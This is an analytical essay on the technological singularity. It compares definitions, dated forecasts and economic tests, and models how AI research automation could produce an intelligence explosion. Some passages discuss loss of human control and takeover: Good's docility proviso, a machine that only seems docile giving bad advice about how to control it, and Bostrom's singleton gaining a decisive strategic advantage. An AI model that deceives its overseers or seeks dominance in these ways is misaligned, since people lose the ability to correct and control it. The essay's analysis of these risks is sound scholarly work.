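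It is also hard to see what would refute the claim in Altman's essay, because both normal life and strange events have been taken to confirm it. Altman wrote that life in 2025 was "much less weird" than it should have been, and explained this by saying that in a singularity wonders become routine. Others have taken weird events as signs of a singularity. Kahn (2025), in Fortune, described an experimental system that researchers had caught cheating, then wrote that Altman may be right about the event horizon. When AI agents began posting to one another on a social network called Moltbook, Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to*, 2026). People may have written some of the most sensational posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observes that on Altman's version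 each new capability could count as another sign.

Altman did make predictions that could have failed. He expected 2026 to bring systems that find novel insights, and by August OpenAI said its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The prediction looks correct, though the evidence is the company's own account. But it doesn't make the larger claim about a singularity testable, because Altman never says in the essay that a different outcome in 2026 would have counted against it.

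Musk comes closer to Vinge. He says people call it a singularity because they don't know what happens after the event horizon. In March 2026, according to StationLM's transcript *Elon Musk* (2026), he repeated that it is "hard to predict" but also called an economy ten times larger in ten years, which would need growth of about 26% a year, "a fairly comfortable prediction". These statements are consistent only if broad trends remain predictable during the singularity and the details don't, which is true of most decades. The claim "We are in the singularity" also has no date by which it could fail, unlike some of his other forecasts. Electrek notes that one of those has already failed, since in 2024 he predicted human-level AI by 2025.

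The critic Gary Marcus made a similar comparison in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, after Altman repeated the claim in July 2026. He complains that none of the executives has defined the term, then gives four definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. He tests Good's definition with ten tasks from a bet he once made about human-level AI, and counts at most two that current systems can do. The method is sound, though the count is his own and will soon be out of date.

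Marcus and Musk also disagree about control, and their disagreement shows that the popular definition is ambiguous. Marcus says that people can still switch AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't. Musk says that he once advised slowing down and concluded that it was pointless. They may both be right if Marcus takes "beyond human control" to mean that nobody *could* stop the growth and Musk takes it to mean that nobody *will*. OpenAI's suspension of training in September 2026 is evidence that one company can stop its own work, but it doesn't show whether all of them would, which depends on competition and politics.

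### Whether belief in it is a matter of faith

Some critics object to the believers' reasons. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), the abstract of a chapter published the following year, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord say that belief in things "at once weighty and unseen" can rest on rational argument, observed evidence, or faith alone. They find neither argument nor evidence for the singularity, and conclude that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They add that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking.

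The charge that belief in a singularity is a matter of faith depends largely on the premise that there is no argument and no evidence for it. Good did offer an argument, and even if it fails, someone persuaded by it isn't relying on faith. The premise about evidence was easier to defend in 2012, when AI systems contributed little to AI research and there was little to observe. Researchers can now measure that contribution, so belief or disbelief in Good's version can draw on evidence. Even if every believer did rely on faith, a singularity could still happen.

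The charge of vagueness still applies to some of the arguments. Thorstad examined the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for a rapid rise in machine intelligence. He found that many of Bostrom's examples describe how AI might improve quickly without giving evidence that it will, and that others restate the hypothesis. The charge also applies to the announcements that the singularity has begun, since the people who made them would apparently have believed them whatever had happened that year.

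### Which versions can be tested

Good's intelligence explosion can still be tested if the forecaster names a measure of progress in AI research and says how much human involvement is allowed. The claim would be in doubt if AI systems took over most of the research and progress did not speed up. The arrival of Vinge's superhuman intelligence can also be tested with a list of tasks like the one Marcus used, though people will disagree about which tasks to include.

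The popular version is testable once someone decides between "could not stop it" and "would not stop it". The direct test is to order a halt and see whether it holds, but a failed halt would confirm a singularity only when it was too late to do anything about it. A successful halt would show only that people had control on that occasion. Kurzweil's version is partly testable, because his dates, about 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merging of people and computers, could pass without the events happening. But how deep a change must be to transform human life is a matter of judgment, and so is the point at which human affairs stop being "as we know them" in Ulam's remark.

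Defining the singularity as absolute unpredictability works badly, because nobody can use that definition to say what to expect, and the people who invoke it keep making forecasts. A singularity so smooth that nobody can tell when it began is untestable. This second definition also doesn't help the claim about safeguards, because by Altman's account such a singularity was already under way in June 2025, with people still in control of it, so a supervisory agent had nothing left to prevent.

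## What the concept predicts and what it leaves open

People who say that a singularity is coming often seem to also predict a date, a loss of control, and either paradise or extinction. Most of these predictions come from the speaker's other beliefs. Two people can accept Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and still disagree about when it will happen, who will be in charge, and whether anyone should want it.

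### Five points that a version might settle

The table shows what each version of the concept predicts. It leaves out versions that nobody could test and adds one from economics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines the singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year, a rate that would double the economy about every four years. Where a version makes no prediction on a point, the table gives its author's expectation, if there is one.

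| Version | Speed | Height reached | Date | Human control | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: machines design better machines | Rising pace | Far above any human in all intellectual work | Open; he favoured the twentieth century | Open; it depends on the machine's docility | Open; he was hopeful in 1965 and fearful by 1998 |
| Vinge: superhuman minds exist | Open; he expected the fastest change yet | Above human | Open; he expected 2005 to 2030 | Open; he expected people to lose it | Open; he feared the worst |
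| Kurzweil: change transforms human life | Very fast | Enough to make the change irreversible | Open; he expects 2045 | Open; he expects people who merge with machines to gain it | Open; he is hopeful |
| Popular: growth escapes human control | Accelerating | Open | Open | Lost | Open |
| Nordhaus: economic growth takes off | Above 20% a year | Open | Open; he found it was not near | Open | Open |

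Most versions of the concept specify only how fast capabilities would grow, how high they would reach, or both. The popular version also includes loss of human control in its definition. Under that version, warning that a singularity would escape human control only restates the definition. A prediction would have to claim that such an event will happen.

No version of the concept implies that the outcome will be good or that it will be bad. People could be well off even after completely losing control, if whatever took control looked after them.

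### Good's proviso

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso applies to the claim about the last invention, not to the intelligence explosion. In his argument, the explosion still happens if the machine isn't docile, but people have to invent at least one more thing, a way to control it.

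In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat takes Good to mean that people would not know on their own how to control the machine. If they learned how from the machine itself, they would have to trust its advice before they had it under control. A machine that only seemed docile could give them bad advice, and they might not find out in time.

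Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In the 1965 paper, he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain".

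By 1998, Good still expected powerful machines but no longer expected them to benefit people. In biographical notes for an award, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good recalled his old opening line that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also distinguish whether an intelligence explosion happens from whether it goes well, and they recommend ways to make a controlled explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one.

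### What does not follow from a singularity

Predicting human extinction from a singularity requires further premises about what goals the machines would have and whether they could achieve them despite human resistance. Vinge listed extinction as one possibility and doubted that it was the scariest. He also imagined minds about as capable as ours working as components of larger minds, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. He thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions for a singularity, but admitted that the right choices might not be obvious.

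The machines need not be hostile either. Vinge wrote that they would no more be humanity's tools than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Most people have nothing against rabbits, but builders still clear the fields where rabbits live. A machine could likewise refuse to serve people, or harm them, without any ill will.

Vinge also mentions a reason for hope, Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. During an intelligence explosion, every machine would soon have superiors, so it might want the rule to be widely accepted. But a machine's kindness to people would not oblige its successors to be kind to it. Vinge found it hard to explain what anyone would gain by following the rule, and most of his friends did not believe in it.

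The idea that one system would come to dominate the world needs a separate argument. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, Bostrom expects self-improvement to take seconds, hours or days. This would let one AI gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over its rivals and become a "singleton" that controls the future. The argument depends heavily on the size of the leader's head start. If capabilities double every month, a company with a six-month lead has systems 64 times as capable as its nearest rival's, while a one-week lead gives an advantage of less than 20%. Several companies or countries could therefore go through an intelligence explosion at nearly the same time, with none of them dominant.

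A singularity does not require conscious machines. Good defined ultraintelligence by what a machine can do, and he left open whether a machine could feel pain. Vinge wrote of computers that "wake up", and he counted the philosopher John Searle's argument against machine minds among the reasons a singularity might never happen. Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, however well the program performs. Even if he is right, a machine with no understanding in his sense could still design a better one, so the intelligence explosion Good described could still happen.

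None of the five versions requires infinite growth. Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year is very high for a modern economy but finite.

### Describing what nobody can foresee

Vinge wrote that people would have to discard their models of the world at the singularity. He then described the world afterwards in some detail, which raises the question of what he based that description on. If nobody can foresee anything about that world, nobody has grounds to call it dangerous or wonderful, or to say whether safeguards would still work there. Total ignorance also wouldn't justify giving paradise and extinction even odds, because we would have no reason to think they are the only two outcomes.

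The puzzle mostly disappears if a singularity would make only some models fail. Suppose an economist forecasts wages from the number of workers that companies need. Her model would fail if companies no longer needed workers, but an engineer could still calculate how much heat their data centres would produce. A singularity might make most forecasts about politics and jobs worthless without changing the laws of physics.

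People can also predict a result without predicting how it will come about. An ordinary chess player facing Deep Blue could not have guessed its moves but could have been confident of losing, because the player knew both that the computer played well and that it was trying to win. People might know how capable a superhuman AI was without knowing its aims. They could then expect it to achieve those aims, but not say what they were. Following Good's advice to give the machines the aim of serving people would therefore make the future easier to predict as well as safer.

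How much people can foresee also depends on the kind of mind that emerges. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", roughly a human mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. A fast human-like mind would often reach conclusions that people would have reached eventually. But he doubts that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight. If the gap between people and strong superhumanity is like the gap between dogs and people, thinking harder may not help people much in predicting what such a mind would do. Vinge admits that he can offer only analogies for what would happen after the singularity.

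Predictions about the period before a singularity don't raise this puzzle. Vinge expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs and new ideas to spread faster, and anyone can check whether those things happen. Forecasts of a date can also be checked.

### The dated forecasts

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, although a single miss can't prove that the probability was wrong. More than five decades ago, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) pointed to an earlier argument that such a machine would arrive within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

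Good predicted the method more accurately. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, which is roughly how companies build today's leading models. However, he also thought the artificial neurons might communicate by radio.

In 1993, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. He also wrote, more cautiously, that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is about four years away.

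Vinge based his prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which did continue. Nordhaus put the brain's capacity at around 10¹⁸ computations a second, and by his figures the fastest supercomputer of 2016 reached almost a tenth of that. The brain figure is very uncertain, and Vinge had warned that developing the software would probably involve many false starts.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and neither date has arrived. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes a similar forecast that economic growth would make America's debt look small by 2040. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, or by about 2033.

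The open forecasts have not failed because their deadlines, such as 2045, are still in the future as of 2026, so their record so far is not evidence that they are accurate. The failed forecasts do not refute the concept, since none of the definitions includes a date, but they give some reason to distrust confident dates. Vinge mentioned a colleague's complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years.

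### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus worked out what signs an approaching economic singularity should produce and checked the American economy for them, without trying to guess a date.

His starting point is that cheap computing doesn't automatically speed up the rest of the economy. People still need goods such as food that computers can't supply, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. If software makes up 2% of a restaurant's costs, free software would cut those costs by at most 2%. Much depends on how readily businesses can substitute information technology for other inputs, which economists measure by the "elasticity of substitution". If it is above 1, businesses respond to cheaper computing by using so much more that it takes a growing share of their costs. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and further improvements in computing matter less and less.

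In his model, an elasticity above 1 means that computing capital eventually does almost all the production. The growth of the economy then approaches

growth rate = h + s·(Y/K)

Here h is how fast computing capital improves each year, s is the share of output that people invest, Y is output and K is the stock of capital. Y/K grows at the rate h. Suppose h is 10% and the second term starts at 5%, so the economy grows by 15% a year. The second term doubles about every seven years, so growth reaches 20% after seven years, 30% after fourteen and 50% after twenty-one. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output is still finite on every date.

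Computing capital improves at a constant rate in this model, so an economic singularity doesn't need an intelligence explosion. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) similarly distinguishes automating production, which lets machines copy themselves, from automating research, which lets them improve themselves. It finds that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth.

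The model also shows why fast growth doesn't settle whether the outcome is good. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital ends up with nearly all the income, but by year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year, because even workers' tiny share of such an enormous output is worth a lot.

Nordhaus proposed six tests in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021. The main later update is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which keeps three of his tests and adds other indicators. The table compares the results in the 2017 version of his paper with the Lab's assessment of 1 July 2026.

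| Expected sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Not used: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not used: the ratio might fall instead |
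| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | Not used: no regular data yet |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and was only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income was rising by roughly half a percentage point a year. In his simulation, economic growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%, which would happen around 2100 at the current pace, give or take twenty years.

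This date is weaker evidence than the test results. Nordhaus got it by extending a straight line, but his own model predicts a curve that bends sharply upwards. A straight line shows when the threshold would arrive without acceleration, and whether there will be any is the question at issue.

Two of the Stanford Lab's twelve indicators show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. Overall, the Lab sees "no decisive evidence". An indicator counts as mild evidence if it exceeds 80% of the values the Lab simulates from earlier data, and as strong evidence if it exceeds 95%. By chance alone, two or three should pass the lower threshold, so six is more than expected. But several indicators measure similar things, such as spending on software, so they tend to rise together.

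The two strong results are also less impressive than the label suggests. The Lab compares current values with the level its fitted trend had reached in 2010, so a steady rise that began long before modern AI counts as evidence. The Lab itself says that capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets are both continuing their historical upward trends. Output and productivity, which should eventually show the clearest rise, show nothing unusual.

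Some economists already see AI's effect in the productivity figures. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), infers that AI is contributing a lot to productivity because output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* finds weaker evidence in the economy as a whole. It estimates that productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average, and notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Brown may be right about his sector, but gains in one sector fall far short of an economic singularity.

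Official figures may miss some of AI's benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. That is well under 1% of the American economy, so counting it would not bring growth anywhere near 20% a year.

None of these tests would reliably detect an intelligence explosion in its early stages. If an AI company's models began designing better models, the company might appear in the national accounts for some time as little more than a large buyer of chips and electricity.

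## The argument that AI progress will run away

Economic statistics would be slow to reveal an intelligence explosion, so the argument for expecting one rests mostly on how AI research works. The strength of that argument also determines how much safeguards would need to prevent.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's stricter version

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument has four steps, though he left the third unstated:

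1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
4. So that machine could design a machine better than itself, and its successors could do the same.

Without step 3, we would know only that the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines might still be worse than the one that designed them. Step 1 compares the machine with individual people, however clever, but building an AI system takes a company with many researchers. This difference probably doesn't defeat the argument, because a company could run many copies of the machine.

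A bigger problem is that a series of ever better machines need not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives the example of a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last. Starting from 100, it would go to 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, improving forever without reaching 200. Good also gave no reason to think the steps would be quick.

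David Chalmers made the argument stricter in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to prevent it. His argument goes like this:

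1. There will be AI before long (he allowed centuries), unless there are defeaters.
2. AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards, unless there are defeaters.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards, unless there are defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before long, unless there are defeaters.

For premise 1, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it too. Premise 2 depends on people building AI by a method they can extend. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend that method to create superhuman minds. Machine learning can probably be extended, because engineers can improve the software and run it on more computers.

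Premise 3 relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as intelligent as the original. In Walsh's example the thesis is false, and intelligence levels off. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how research works, and philosophers can't settle that by argument alone.

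Chalmers also tried to avoid assuming a single scale of intelligence, an assumption Chollet would later attack. His argument, like Good's, needs only one self-improving ability, such as skill at AI research, but he added the condition that this ability tends to go together with other abilities people care about.

### A model of the feedback

Economists have an equation that turns the proportionality thesis into a number researchers can try to measure:

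dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software, which most versions of the model measure by how much a fixed amount of computing power can achieve. R is research effort, t is time and c is a constant. λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, steady effort produces exponential growth. If β is 1, steady effort adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

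According to the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, several recent models of AI research start from this equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. The new element is where the research effort comes from. While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company hires. Once AI systems do it, R rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with k·A, where k is a constant, gives

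dA/dt = c·k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, which happens when r = λ/β is greater than 1. Here r is the returns to research, or roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort more than doubles the AI workforce, which is enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, but if r is 0.8, the workforce grows too slowly to do so.

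In this model, each doubling of the software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1, an r of 1.2 gives a β of about 0.83, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With the same λ, an r of 0.8 gives a β of 1.25, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long.

The table shows the effect of these ratios when the first doubling takes 4.5 months. That figure comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which cites an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of training about that often. Its 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

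| r (with λ = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 111 | 737 |
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 28 | 37 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 15 | 16 |

When r is near 1, small differences in it greatly change how fast AI improves. A millionfold improvement takes 61 years if r is 0.8 and about three years if r is 1.2, so an estimate of r has to be quite accurate to be of much use.

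Ord points out that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with a growing number of AI researchers who are no cleverer than before. He treats this model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

### Estimates of r and of the size of an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known attempt to apply the model to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They used historical estimates of how much research effort it took to improve software in areas such as computer vision, and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

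In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how large the explosion would be. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching its limits. They concluded that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten years into that time. The inputs are largely their own judgments, and their range for r includes values at which progress would not accelerate.

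Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a subfield. If they drew a subfield's boundaries badly, they could have counted too many researchers or too few, and their estimate of r would be wrong unless the number left out grew at the same rate as the number they counted.

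Chan and colleagues list other reasons why r might differ from these estimates. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low. The equation has a track record only with growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an explosion would be far faster.

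Despite these doubts, the paper works through an example using the central estimates. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, though. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while Jones's model normally keeps λ at or below 1 because people working at the same time hinder one another. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, but it shows that the speed of an explosion would depend on λ as well as r.

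The calculation also starts from today's pace, although automating the research could produce a large initial jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million automated researchers, and they allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

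This comparison assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than current ones. It also treats 20 million similar workers as if each would have different ideas. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. They see this as a reason to expect more from improvements in capability than their model assumes, but it is just as much a reason to doubt how much additional copies would contribute.

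### Ideas get harder to find

David Thorstad's main objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is that research becomes harder as a field advances, because people make the easy discoveries first. His evidence includes *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of several industries by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. It found that the chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips on schedule. Thorstad concludes that a self-improving AI would also need more and more effort for each gain.

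He is right that ideas got harder to find, but the chip industry is a poor example for his objection. Transistor density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which gives an r of about 5. If every improvement in chips had brought a proportionate increase in the number of researchers, progress would still have accelerated. The objection succeeds only if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

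That reply also has a weakness, because Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which paid for better equipment as well as labour. As Chan and colleagues explain, r is lower when only labour increases, and a software explosion would have to happen with roughly the same chips. So the figure for the chip industry can't show that r is above 1 for AI software.

Thorstad also argues that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth bears the burden of proof, since this is a strong claim and such growth is rare. That seems a reasonable starting point, but predicting a shorter acceleration is a weaker claim. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software reaches physical and computational limits, and they say nobody knows how far away those limits are. If r stayed above 1 for ten doublings before falling, software would still have become about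 a thousand times as efficient.

Another of Walsh's objections is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A system could become much better at chess or translation without becoming any better at designing AI systems. This objection is weaker now than when he wrote, because the leading companies are training AI systems to write code and run experiments. Walsh also notes that the computation some problems require grows exponentially with their size, so even much faster machines can solve only slightly larger ones. That limits what a superintelligence could do, but AI research has so far advanced through approximate methods that work well enough, and it is not clear that it requires exact solutions to such problems.

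### Experiments need scarce computing power

The simple model leaves out that AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a month. If its research staff grew tenfold, it would have ten times as many ideas but could still test only 100 a month. The researchers might choose better experiments, so progress would speed up somewhat, but probably not tenfold.

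How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their result depended on an assumption about the size of experiments, which the data could not test. When they assumed that useful experiments could stay the same size, labour and computing power appeared to replace each other easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Each appeared to be of little use without the other when they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, and that would rule an explosion out.

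Better algorithms don't necessarily remove the computing bottleneck. Suppose an improvement halves the computing power a company needs for any given result. The company can now run twice as many experiments of the old size, but it can also train a model that is effectively twice as large on the same chips. If only experiments near that larger scale are informative, the company can run no more of them than before.

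Some improvements may also work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when trained with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when trained with little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. A company with automated researchers and a fixed number of chips would then progress rapidly for a while and stop until it bought more hardware.

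However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at such predictions. They might also find ways to run experiments with less compute, or make some advances without experiments. All of this is plausible, but nobody has shown how much difference these improvements would make. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but he still called compute bottlenecks "very plausible" in *Updates from METR report* (2026).

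Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to get better evidence. The most direct is for companies to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing power is not much of a bottleneck yet.

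### Slow tasks hold back the rest

Even with unlimited chips, machines may not be able to speed up some AI research tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues more generally that when production needs several things that can't replace one another, growth is limited by whichever is essential and hard to improve.

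Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work that AI can do and 10 on decisions that only people can make. Even if AI does its share instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so progress can become at most ten times as fast, however capable the AI becomes.

But the limit rises if AI takes over more of the work. If people are needed for one day in a hundred instead of ten, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, which found that fast enough automation could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. The study covers research on both software and hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about software alone. Chan and colleagues also admit that they have no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

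Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software itself. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the computing power that training needs. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. Code that already uses the chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a time and slows when the easy part of the problem runs out.

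Data could be another bottleneck. According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Companies have partly got around this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. This method suits AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure what happens, better than biology, where experiments are slow and expensive.

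Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so progress in algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration elsewhere.

### How long each generation takes

The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next. But companies have to build and train a new system before they can use it. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it greatly affects the mathematics.

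If the generation time never falls below some minimum, AI capabilities can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is, because only a limited number of generations fit into a limited time and each adds a finite amount. A finite-time singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total is finite. If they are two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit, so they don't produce a finite-time singularity.

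Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Training runs for the most advanced models can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can shorten the cycle by making training more efficient or by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but it is unclear by how much.

Growth that never becomes infinite could still leave people very little time to react. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every three months and each one's capability is the square of the previous one's. Starting from 2, capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite as the default result of a strong feedback loop.

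His argument is a bigger problem for the forecast that a year's progress could eventually take five weeks, because a single three-month training run takes more than twice that long. To reach that pace, companies would need much shorter runs, much larger improvements from each run, or many improvements that don't require retraining.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues argue that automating AI research would not by itself guarantee an explosion, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still slow progress. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

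Their test traces one cycle of the feedback loop, in which a more capable model adds to research effort, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and the better algorithms produce a more capable model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Among existing models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equally large improvement in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Gaining one point therefore takes an efficiency improvement of roughly 15%.

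They also estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year, so 15% more effort should eventually lead to about 15% more efficiency. If each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 15%, progress accelerates. For example, Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research over 15% more productive.

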